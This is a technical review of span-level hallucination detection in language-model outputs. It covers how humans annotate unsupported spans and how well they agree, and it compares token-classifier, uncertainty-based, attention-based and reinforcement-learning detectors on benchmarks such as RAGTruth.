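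People agree with each other so little that this standard is easy to beat. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 of the human annotations and judged only 45.3% correct. They also checked 216 model annotations from data-to-text and a second task, detecting propaganda in news articles, and judged 49.5% correct. The figure was 56.4% for models that reason before answering. An annotation can also be correct without matching anyone else's. Only 24% of the text in the models' correct annotations overlapped with human annotations of the same category, or 51% when category was ignored.

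The models had particular trouble distinguishing contradictions from unsupported additions. When a human and a model marked the same data-to-text error and the human labeled it "not checkable", the model labeled it "contradictory" more often than "not checkable" (52 cases against 32, averaged across models). The models also flagged slightly rounded values as misleading and sometimes misread the data, for example by stating that a record had no wind speeds when it did. More explicit guidelines might help with rounding, but not with misreading.

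Results were worse on hotel summaries, which models write from prose descriptions. For longer descriptions, Schmidtová and colleagues found an F1 of 0.20 between two groups of human annotators. Measured against the first group, GPT-4o scored 0.09 and Gemma 3 scored 0.07. GPT-4o marked far more spans than people did, while o3-mini marked very few, though accurately. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

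Kasner and colleagues estimate that annotating a thousand data-to-text outputs costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. They conclude that the benefits of automatic span annotation already outweigh its problems, but advise checking a model against a sample annotated by experts before using it on a new task. Their results make that advice seem sensible, since a model's agreement with crowd workers shows little about whether its annotations are right.

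### Where a span begins and ends

Even annotators who agree about an error may mark different words. In the ultrasound example from Niu and colleagues, a model said to schedule 3D ultrasounds "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", a range that the source gives only for good pictures. There are several reasonable ways to mark this error, with positions counted from the start of the instruction:

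| Marked text | Interval | Characters | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 and 32 weeks" | [53, 68) | 15 | New numbers would correct the sentence |
| "best" | [90, 94) | 4 | Changing it to "good" would also correct the sentence |
| "between 20 and 32 weeks" to "best pictures" | [45, 103) | 58 | These words together express the false claim; RAGTruth's annotators marked them |
| The full instruction | [0, 103) | 103 | A reader would follow the instruction as a whole |

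One possible rule is to mark the fewest words whose replacement would make the text faithful. This is convenient for editing, but it doesn't always give a unique answer. "20 and 32 weeks" and "best" are both short corrections, but the spans don't overlap, so comparing the two markings would show no agreement.

Marking the whole claim avoids that choice, because the longer span contains both possible corrections. It also shows a reader that the problem lies in the link between the weeks and the quality of the pictures. However, it also includes words that are correct on their own, such as "of pregnancy". Marking the full instruction would be even easier to do consistently, but it would flag the harmless advice to schedule an appointment and lose much of the precision that makes spans useful.

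Some guidelines include rules for particular words. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false spans in fake news, excludes prepositions from the start and end of a span. Under this rule, the ultrasound span would begin at "20", not "between". Such rules remove some trivial differences between annotators but not the larger ones. Annotators in *MisSpans* still agreed much less often on exact spans than on spans that overlapped.

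Detectors and annotators can disagree about a span's boundaries by many words. Huang and Lane compared human spans from their collection with those of a detector that used GPT-5-mini. Where the two overlapped, the detector's span was on average 23 words longer when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. Annotation conventions also differ within the collection. Spans in some datasets contain as few words as possible, while those in others cover broader phrases, so the same way of marking can lower a detector's score on one dataset and raise it on another.

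### How often annotators agree

RAGTruth's annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. Each task page showed a source with all six models' outputs. Two annotators labelled every output independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably.

The first two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole outputs, far more than chance would predict. If each had labelled a random 43.1% of the outputs hallucinated, the rate in the finished corpus, they would have agreed about 51% of the time. The annotators' 78.8% agreement on spans is harder to interpret, because Niu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it or whether partly overlapping spans count as agreement.

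Agreement can be much lower, as on hotel summaries, where Schmidtová and colleagues found an F1 between annotators of 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, even ignoring the error type. Only 24% of their crowd workers passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. Workers who couldn't quickly find information in the description often marked it as an error. This mistake is especially likely for baseless information, because confirming that something is absent means reading the entire source. The same team reports in *HotelCheckSpan* that annotators can agree on whole examples but disagree about the spans within them.

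Expert annotators also disagree about borderline cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on whole summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted categories alone. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third category and benign summaries counted as consistent. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

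The annotation procedure can raise agreement. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a dataset of Arabic questions and answers, a reviewer checked spans that an expert had already marked. The original and reviewed spans had a character-level F1 of 0.88. This figure isn't comparable with agreement between people who start from unmarked text, because a reviewer who sees an existing span may accept boundaries they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

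### Missing labels and doubtful labels

Two annotators can agree and still miss the same error. Yu and colleagues describe two attempts to find hallucinations that RAGTruth's original annotators missed. In RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 outputs, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 test-set outputs themselves to create RAGTruth-Enhance, and report finding 1.68 times more hallucination cases than in the original labels.

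The tenfold increase in marked spans in RAGTruth++ probably overstates the problem for the whole corpus. Its 408 outputs originally had about 0.2 marked spans each, compared with an average of 0.8 across RAGTruth, so they don't look typical. Annotation conventions also affect the count, since applying a stricter standard or splitting long spans would raise it. RAGTruth-Enhance gives a better idea of the scale because it covers nearly the whole test set. But two of the researchers behind a new detector created those labels and then used them to evaluate it, so independent re-annotation would be valuable.

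If the original labels are as incomplete as these efforts suggest, a detector's measured precision will be too low, because any real error it finds that the annotators missed will count as a false alarm. A model trained on the same labels may also learn to ignore such errors.

Huang and Lane examined the opposite problem, which is human-marked spans that may not be errors. Their GPT-5-mini detector touched 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans in SHAM-Bench (74.9%), counting any overlap as a touch. They then asked GPT-5.4 to explain the other 2,524:

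| Explanation for the missed span | Share |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Taken at face value, about 1,600 marked spans, or 16% of the total, have doubtful labels. But "labelling error" here includes acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicate spans and fragments with odd boundaries, as well as spans that the source directly supports. Some of these are clear mistakes, while others only reflect the original annotators' stricter standard. For example, RAGTruth counts "cooked onions" as a hallucination, but another judge could reasonably call it a modest inference.

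The 64% figure also depends on GPT-5.4 alone. Huang and Lane didn't have experts verify its explanations, and they describe the shares as approximate. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, in which case GPT-5.4 would tend to agree with the detector. The figure isn't an error rate for RAGTruth, because SHAM-Bench combines six datasets, including FaithBench, which has questionable and benign cases.

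The audit and the re-annotations don't contradict each other. The audit covered only spans that people had marked and the detector had missed, so it couldn't reveal missing labels. RAGTruth probably contains some doubtful spans and also lacks labels for some real errors. The evidence for missing labels is stronger, since it comes from people who reread the outputs against their sources.

### Errors that no single span holds

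Some unfaithful texts contain no phrase that is wrong by itself. Omissions are the clearest example, and Kasner and colleagues say that span annotation isn't suitable for them. Sometimes an omission makes the remaining words misleading, such as when a text describes a hotel that is quiet in winter as "a quiet hotel", and an annotator can mark those words. Otherwise, annotators need a separate label for the whole output or a way to mark the missing passage in the source.

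Misattribution means attaching correct information to the wrong person, thing or source. In an example from Bao and colleagues, goldfish weigh 1 pound in the source, while koi weigh up to 2 pounds and grow to 2 metres. The summary correctly gives the koi's length as up to 2 metres but gives their weight as 1 pound, which is the goldfish's weight. An annotator can mark "1 pound", although the number is wrong only because the sentence is about koi.

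An unsupported link between two facts can be harder to locate. Another of their passages mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album of the same name by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary places the song on the album. Only the connection is unsupported, so an annotator could mark the words that express it. If a summary instead introduced the song and continued with "It is James Taylor's fourteenth album", the false connection would depend on the word "It". Marking only that word would be precise, but would probably confuse a reader.

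Errors in order are similarly hard to mark. Suppose a recipe says to let a cake cool and then ice it, and the output says "Ice the cake. Then let it cool." Both steps are in the recipe, but the output reverses them. An annotator could mark "Then", either step, or both sentences. Marking both sentences captures the error but also suggests that each step is unsupported.

Two statements can also contradict each other even though each has support in the source. For example, one retrieved passage may give a library's opening time as nine and another as ten. An answer could start by giving the time as nine and end by warning that the doors stay locked until ten. An annotator who looks for support anywhere in the source would pass both statements, but the first stage of Yu and colleagues' detector would fail both, because there a contradiction in any part of the source outweighs support elsewhere.

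The usual format for span labels makes such cases hard to record. Kasner and colleagues define an annotation as a start position, an end position and a category, with no field to link one span to another. An annotator who marks both opening times therefore records two errors, although correcting either time would remove the conflict.

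## Detectors that label each output token

A token classifier gives every token in an output a probability of being hallucinated, and neighbouring tokens with high probabilities form a span. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained LettuceDetect, a small, free detector of this type, on RAGTruth. Several later projects adapted it to other languages or used it as a baseline.

### From one sequence to a set of spans

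LettuceDetect finds spans in five steps:

1. It joins the source, the question and the output into one sequence, with special tokens between them.
2. An encoder processes the whole sequence. An encoder is a language model that produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token instead of writing new text. Each vector depends on the tokens on both sides, so the vector for a date in the output can reflect a different date in the source.
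3. A final layer converts the vector of each output token into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. The detector flags every token with a probability above a threshold, normally 0.5.
5. It merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.

Suppose a restaurant's record gives its Friday opening time as 11:00 and lists takeout but not delivery. A model writes "It opens at 10:00 on Friday and offers takeout or delivery", and an annotator marks "10:00" and "or delivery". Treating each word as one token, a detector might give these invented probabilities:

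| It | opens | at | 10:00 | on | Friday | and | offers | takeout | or | delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The threshold determines which spans come out. Precision, recall and F1 here count characters.

| Threshold | Spans | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | "10:00" | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
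| 0.5 | "10:00", "delivery" | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | "at 10:00", "Friday", "or delivery" | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | "at 10:00 on Friday", "or delivery" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the low probability of "on" splits one phrase into two spans, a common problem when a detector labels tokens separately. A threshold of 0.45 would reproduce the annotator's marking exactly, but a developer can only find a good threshold by trying several on labelled examples. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025) did this in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* for Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which teams marked hallucinated spans in 14 languages. Their token classifier was under-confident, and its spans improved when they lowered the threshold below 0.5.

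### Training

Each output token in the training data has a label *y*, which is 1 inside a human-marked span and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the detector gives the correct label a low probability:

loss = −(1/|*A*|) × Σₜ [ *y*ₜ log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *p*ₜ) ]

The sum runs over the set *A* of output tokens, and *p*ₜ is the predicted probability that token *t* is hallucinated. In the restaurant example, "or" would add 0.78 to the sum and "10:00" only 0.09, so a training step would do more to correct the prediction for "or". Source and question tokens have no labels and don't count towards the loss, but the encoder still uses them to classify the output tokens.

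*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that giving hallucinated tokens extra weight in the loss, to offset their rarity, made the detector flag too much supported text. Recall rose, but precision fell sharply, and plain cross-entropy gave the best F1. Adding question-answering data in which 89% to 100% of the answers contained hallucinations also lowered F1, because it biased the detector toward predicting hallucinations.

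### Context length and speed

A token classifier can only check an output against the part of the source that fits into its input. Kobus and colleagues' encoder accepted up to 512 tokens, which left room for one retrieved passage. Adding that passage raised their intersection over union (IoU) for English from 0.42 to 0.51. IoU is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

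LettuceDetect accepts 4,096 tokens, enough for the longest example in RAGTruth, which has 2,632. Contracts and clinical reports are often much longer, so Liu and colleagues extended an encoder to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens, after using a language model to insert errors into half of the responses. Their detector had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a detector limited to 8,000 tokens.

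Liu and colleagues attribute the shorter-context model's failure to evidence that lay outside its window. This can't be the whole explanation, since a detector that finds no evidence for a claim ought to flag it. Truncation may also have removed part of the response, which comes last in the sequence, but they don't say how they shortened the inputs.

The detector with the longer, 32,000-token window scored lower than LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, with a token-level F1 of 0.53 against 0.62. In a separate test, the extended encoder could use evidence about 2,000 tokens away but had difficulty beyond 4,000, so the detector may not make good use of all of a long document even when it fits in the window.

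Token classifiers are fast because one pass through the encoder gives the probabilities for every output token, whereas a model that writes out its findings needs a further step for each token it writes. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. Longer inputs take more time. Liu and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds per example at 512 tokens and 63 milliseconds at 24,000, in batches of eight.

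### Results on RAGTruth

Kovács and Recski trained two versions of LettuceDetect, with 150 million and 396 million parameters. The table compares them with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues trained to write out hallucinated spans. All figures are based on character counts over the whole test set instead of averages over outputs.

| Task | Large: precision | Large: recall | Large: F1 | Base: F1 | Llama 2 13B: F1 |
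|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
| Data-to-text | 64.7 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| Summarisation | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| All tasks | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The large version of Kovács and Recski's detector beats Llama 2, a model more than thirty times its size, on every task. They had to write their own scoring code because Niu and colleagues hadn't released their span-level code, so small differences between the two models' scores may not be meaningful.

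LettuceDetect does worst on summaries, where it finds only about a third of the hallucinated text. This may be partly because errors are rarer in summaries. In the same test set, hallucinated tokens make up 2.9% of the tokens in summaries, 4.1% in data-to-text output and 5.0% in answers, calculated from the counts in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025). The detectors in that paper generally had a higher F1 on texts where a larger share of the tokens was hallucinated.

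In a comparison by Dong and colleagues, LettuceDetect had the highest F1 on question answering, slightly ahead of their own SOPO (63.9), which has ten times as many parameters. But SOPO was 11 points better on summaries. All these results come from the corpus that supplied the training data, and Huang and Lane found that trained detectors often do worse on other data.

### PsiloQA and automatic labels

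Human span labels are expensive and mostly cover English text. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) created PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 labelled answers in 14 languages, without human annotators. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 language models, most of them small, answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each model's answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tagged any inconsistent words. For example, one passage gives the lithographer Lillian Richter's year of birth as 1915, and a model answered 1932.

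Finally, automatic filters removed 6,575 items, such as refusals and questions that made no sense without the passage. Labelling cost about $535, less than one cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues roughly estimate that human labelling of RAGTruth's question-answering part cost $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer.

The models answered from memory, so their mistakes are real but mostly come from gaps in knowledge. PsiloQA therefore gives a detector many examples of wrong names and dates, but none like RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, in which a model had the right passage and combined its facts wrongly. About 80% of PsiloQA's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 43% in RAGTruth, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on such imbalanced data can make a detector flag too much.

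GPT-4o labelled text under different instructions from those given to RAGTruth's annotators. Its prompt defines an inconsistency as something related to the topic of the question, so GPT-4o can leave an off-topic addition unmarked even though RAGTruth's annotators would call it baseless.

Three people checked 100 of the English answers. The average IoU between their markings was 76.8%, and GPT-4o's IoU with their combined markings was 71.0%. This is good agreement for span annotation, but they didn't check answers in the other 13 languages.

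Rykov and colleagues used PsiloQA to train mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters. It had the best IoU of the methods they tested in 12 of the 14 languages, including English, where it scored 70.7%. Training on all languages together worked better than training a separate detector for each, except in English, where IoU fell by 1.4 points. GPT-4o also labelled the test answers, so these scores measure how well mmBERT matches GPT-4o's labels.

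Other researchers create training data by inserting errors. Kobus and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write correct answers and then add a hallucination to each, producing about 48,000 examples. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends LettuceDetect to Danish and Icelandic, using a language model to generate both the hallucinated answers and their token labels. The positions of inserted errors are known, but the errors may not resemble those that models make naturally.

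### Uncertainty as a sign of error

Some methods look for signs of hallucination in a language model's own behaviour, often without any training on labelled errors. The simplest use the probability that a model gives each token. The likelihood score of token *x*ᵢ is

−log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

and is high when the token was improbable given the text before it. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens *v*:

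−Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Both scores measure unpredictability rather than error. A rare but correct surname that the model gives a probability of 0.001 has a likelihood score of 6.9, while a wrong year with a probability of 0.5 scores only 0.7. Entropy is also high wherever many continuations would be reasonable, such as at the start of a sentence.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests five uncertainty scores on the ChatGPT biographies in HalluEntity, where 15% of the entities are hallucinated. The table shows results with probabilities from Llama 3 8B, at the threshold that gives each score its best F1.

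| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Claim-conditioned probability uses an entailment model to ignore alternative tokens that mean the same as the chosen one or are unrelated to it. Its best result here equals that of flagging every entity. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. This weighting can hide errors in repeated names, because deleting only "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the sentence's measured meaning.

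Focus scores only keywords such as names, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones. It is clearly the best of the five, but it often flags correct names as hallucinations, including the film title "A Bronx Tale".

The likelihood score also makes mistakes that depend on a word's position in the sentence. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, but the score produces more false alarms near the start and misses more errors near the end. Using a larger language model rarely helped.

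Rykov and colleagues' results on PsiloQA support the same conclusion. Focus, claim-conditioned probability and plain token probability all had an IoU of 45.7% in English, probably because the best threshold for each marked the whole output.

The writing model received no source in either test. Uncertainty may be an even weaker signal in conditional generation, because a model can copy a number from the source with high confidence and attach it to the wrong thing.

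These scores also require token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full. Yeh and colleagues got around this by running ChatGPT's text through open models. The scores then measure how unlikely the text is under the open models, which isn't the same as ChatGPT's own uncertainty.

Resampling doesn't require probabilities. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, generated 20 answers per question with a small Llama model and checked whether short windows of the original answer had close and consistent matches among the new ones. In Mu-SHROOM, this method beat the baseline of marking every character as hallucinated in 11 of 14 languages, though often narrowly. In English, its IoU was 0.37, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. They attribute many false alarms to noise in the new answers. A correct fact that the small model doesn't know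 would also look like a hallucination.

### Comparing text with and without its source

If a token comes from the source, removing the source should change how a language model processes it. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs an open model over the same answer twice, with and without the retrieved passages, and subtracts one set of internal vectors from the other. A small classifier trained on span labels then scores each token from the difference. The method needs the generated text but not access to the model that produced it.

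A supported token can look unsupported if it repeats something from earlier in the answer, because the model can then predict the token without the source. CORTEX therefore includes a second feature that accounts for the source's influence on the preceding tokens.

CORTEX also smooths its scores, because human annotators usually mark runs of words. The smoothing assumes that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. A single token between two clearly faithful ones would then need an initial score above 0.99995 for its smoothed score to pass 0.5, and a run of tokens that each score 0.9 would need to be at least five tokens long. Smoothing suits long spans but could erase a one-word error such as a wrong year.

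Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, compare a model's next-token probabilities given the real passages and given random ones. They combine this with a measure of how late in the model's layers the final prediction forms, which they treat as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training. The method needs token probabilities and internal states from the generating model or a substitute. It could flag a faithful statement as a hallucination if the model had already learned the fact and would have written the same words without the source.

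*RAGognizer* (2026) adds a small classifier to the generating model and trains the two together on tokens labeled as hallucinated or faithful. On average, it distinguished hallucinated tokens from faithful ones better than both classifiers added after training and scores based on token probabilities. Only someone who can retrain the generating model can use this method.

### Attention patterns

In a language model, attention weights control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Ogasa and Arase compute three values for each output token at every attention head: how much attention the token receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier ones. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 3,072 values. A classifier trained on RAGTruth uses these values to label the tokens. Its last layer, a conditional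 random field, chooses the most probable sequence of labels as a whole, which makes fragmented spans less likely.

Ogasa and Arase read the attention weights from a separate, open model that processes the finished text, so the generating model can be closed. In one summary that gave the wrong dates for free entry to national parks, their detector marked "April 18-19 and 25-26", leaving out only the "on" that annotators had included. The same Llama model missed the error when it was trained to report spans directly.

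| Task | Attention features: F1 | Llama 3 8B trained directly: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Data-to-text | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| Summarisation | 42.7 | 41.6 |

These scores are token-level and LettuceDetect's are character-level, so they are only roughly comparable, although Dong and colleagues list both detectors in one table.

For answers to questions, the attention-based detector flagged too many tokens, with a precision of 47.7 and a recall of 68.7. It found 74% of the tokens in evident baseless information but only 4% of those in evident conflicts. The directly trained Llama found only 8% of the tokens in evident conflicts. Conflicts in answers therefore seem hard for both approaches, though the test set contains only about 500 such tokens.

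Ogasa and Arase assume that a token may be unreliable if it receives little attention from later tokens. But a correct detail, such as a phone number at the end of a restaurant description, may also receive little attention because nothing else depends on it.

### Semantic roles and entailment

Another approach divides the output into meaningful phrases before checking it. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, when and where. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, use it to split an answer into phrases such as "Petra van Staveren", "won" and "a silver medal". An entailment model then compares each phrase with a reference text. Mu-SHROOM supplied no source passages, so they had GPT-4 produce the reference. The final score is

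score = α × entailment + (1 − α) × confidence

where α sets the balance between the two parts and the confidence is meant to come from the generating model's token scores. A phrase with a score below 0.5 becomes a hallucinated span.

The phrase "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China" had an entailment probability of 0.011, a confidence of 0.111 and a final score of 0.051, which implies that α was 0.6. The confidence seems to depend only on the phrase's length, since 0.111 is one ninth and the phrase has nine tokens, counting the comma. Read literally, the published formula gives 1/*n* for any phrase of *n* tokens, however sure the model was. A nine-token phrase would need an entailment probability of about 0.76 to pass, while a single word would need only 0.17.

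This may help explain the weak results. IoU was 0.358 in English, barely above the 0.349 from marking every character. In Arabic, the best IoU was 0.28, below the 0.361 from marking every character.

The method can also flag a correct phrase because the reference text omits it. A phrase may also be hard to judge on its own, since "a silver medal" doesn't identify who won it. Cattan and colleagues avoid this problem by using question-and-answer pairs, each of which ties a participant to an action.

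## Detectors that write out the unsupported phrases

A generative detector is a language model that takes the source and the output and lists the phrases it classifies as hallucinated. A string search then finds each phrase's start and end positions in the output. The model can also write out its reasoning before the list, and recent work has mostly tried to improve that reasoning through training.

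Niu and colleagues released an early detector with RAGTruth. They trained Llama 2 13B for one pass through the corpus to read a source and an output, then write out the phrases that humans had marked as unsupported. Over the whole test set, its character-level precision was 55.6, its recall 50.2 and its F1 52.7. It easily beat GPT-4-turbo, which was only prompted and flagged too much supported text. Newer detectors score higher than both, but prompted models still tend to lose points by over-flagging.

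### From a listed phrase to a position

Su and colleagues prompt the model to write numbered reasoning steps, then a JSON list of hallucinated phrases. An empty list means the model found no hallucinations.

The search can go wrong even when the model identifies the error correctly. Suppose a source says that a kitchen closes at 10 pm and the bar at midnight, and the output reads "The kitchen closes at 10 pm and the bar closes at 10 pm." Only the second "10 pm", at [50, 55), is an error. The table shows what happens when a detector quotes this error in different ways.

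| Phrase in the list | Result of the search | Marked interval | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 pm" | Takes the first match | [22, 27) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "10 pm" | Takes every match | [22, 27) and [50, 55) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "the bar closes at 10 pm" | Finds a single match | [32, 55) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| "10 p.m." | Finds no match | None | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

Su and colleagues describe this step as a search for matching content, which leaves open what to do with repeated phrases. Short phrases cause a related problem, since a search for "5 mg" also matches the end of "15 mg". A developer could ask the model to quote a few words of context with each phrase, use the context to find the right place, and mark only the phrase.

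Detectors can misquote a phrase because language models tend to tidy up text as they copy it. One RAGTruth answer describes white blood cells as having "a irregular, amoeba-like shape". Su and colleagues' detector copied the phrase with its grammatical mistake, so the search could find it. If the detector had written "an irregular", an exact search would have failed, and the detector would have received the same score as if it had missed the phrase. A search that tolerates small differences would help, but it could also match a similar phrase elsewhere in the output.

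Token classifiers avoid these problems because they label positions directly, but Su and colleagues point out that it's unclear how to make a token classifier reason before it answers.

### Training with span-F1 as the reward

Reasoning doesn't help much by itself. When Su and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, its average F1 on RAGTruth was 16.0 without reasoning and 16.2 with it. They then ran the model up to 100 times on each example and kept the answer that best matched the human labels. Reasoning gave much better results in this test, which may be partly because it made the answers more varied. This method can't be used as a detector, because choosing the best answer requires the labels. But the result suggests that the model can sometimes reason its way to a good answer, and reinforcement learning can make such answers more frequent.

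Their method, RL4HS, trains the model with a reward based on F1 for a single output, or span-F1. If *S* is the set of human-marked spans and *Ŝ* the set that the model lists, the reward is

*R* = 1 if *S* and *Ŝ* are both empty, and span-F1(*Ŝ*, *S*) otherwise

Listing any phrase for a faithful output therefore earns 0, as does listing nothing for a hallucinated one.

Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of responses to the same example, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

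advantage = (*R* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages are meant to separate good responses from bad ones, but Su and colleagues found that responses with an empty list had higher advantages on average than responses that listed any phrases.

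Suppose the model writes four responses about a faithful output and four about RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, in which annotators marked 58 characters.

| Output | Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with RL4HS's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Lists nothing | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Faithful | Lists nothing | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Faithful | Lists a supported phrase | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
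| Faithful | Lists another supported phrase | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Ultrasound | Lists nothing | 0 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| Ultrasound | Lists a supported phrase | 0 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| Ultrasound | Lists "20 and 32 weeks" | 0.41 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Ultrasound | Lists the full instruction | 0.72 | +1.44 | +1.44 |

Without the correction, the three empty lists have an average advantage of +0.36, and the five responses that list something average −0.21. An empty list is easy to write and earns the full reward whenever the output is faithful. When the output is hallucinated, an empty list scores no worse than a wrong phrase. If every response in a group scores 0, their advantages are also 0, so the model isn't discouraged from listing nothing. Su and colleagues saw this effect when they trained with plain GRPO, as precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

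An obvious remedy would be to give a correct empty list a smaller reward, such as 0.5. But this has no effect under GRPO. The rewards for the faithful output would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the advantages would still be +1, +1, −1 and −1. In general, multiplying every reward in a group by a positive constant γ changes nothing, because γ cancels:

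(γ*R* − γ × mean) / (γ × standard deviation) = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

After this division, RL4HS therefore multiplies the advantage by 0.5 for every faithful output. Su and colleagues call this correction class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), and chose 0.5 by testing on validation data. In the example, it brings the average advantage to +0.02 for empty lists and −0.01 for non-empty ones. The model still learns that an empty list is right for a faithful output, but half as strongly. Su and colleagues had already given hallucinated and faithful examples equal weight in the training data, so the bias wasn't simply due to having too few hallucinated examples.

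They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward would have an effect. With a reward of 1 for a correct empty list, average recall was 45.8 and precision 64.1. A reward of 0.5 gave 49.4 and 62.2, and 0.1 gave 52.3 and 53.6. Lower rewards for listing nothing thus made the detector flag more text, as expected, although they describe the trade-off the other way round. They also call this approach inferior to standard GRPO, but the 0.5 version had an F1 of 54.7, slightly above GRPO's 54.2. Changing the reward can therefore work if the division doesn't cancel the change, though the F1 was still below CAPO's 55.9.

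The table compares three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. The last three columns are plain averages over the three tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with scores pooled over the whole test set.

| Training | Summaries: F1 | Questions: F1 | Data-to-text: F1 | Average F1 | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
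| GRPO | 51.2 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| CAPO | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved on supervised training almost entirely through higher precision. The class correction then recovered some recall, mainly on data-to-text, where F1 rose by 4.1 points with standard deviations of at most 0.5. F1 fell slightly on summaries, and its 1.4-point gain on questions was small compared with a standard deviation of 4.4. With a 14-billion-parameter model, supervised training averaged 55.4 and the full method averaged 58.3.

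Dong and colleagues later trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model with both GRPO and CAPO. Compared with GRPO, CAPO raised recall from 55.1 to 58.7 but lowered precision from 66.4 to 62.2, so F1 rose only from 60.2 to 60.4. The correction seems to work as Su and colleagues intended, but whether it improves F1 depends on how much recall the uncorrected model was losing.

### What the written reasoning contains

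Readers may hope a detector's reasoning will explain why it flagged a phrase. In an example from Su and colleagues, a description of Benchmark Eatery, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, says it offers "catering services", but the restaurant's record doesn't list catering. Before training, the model wrongly included catering among the services it found in the record and flagged nothing. After training, it flagged "catering services".

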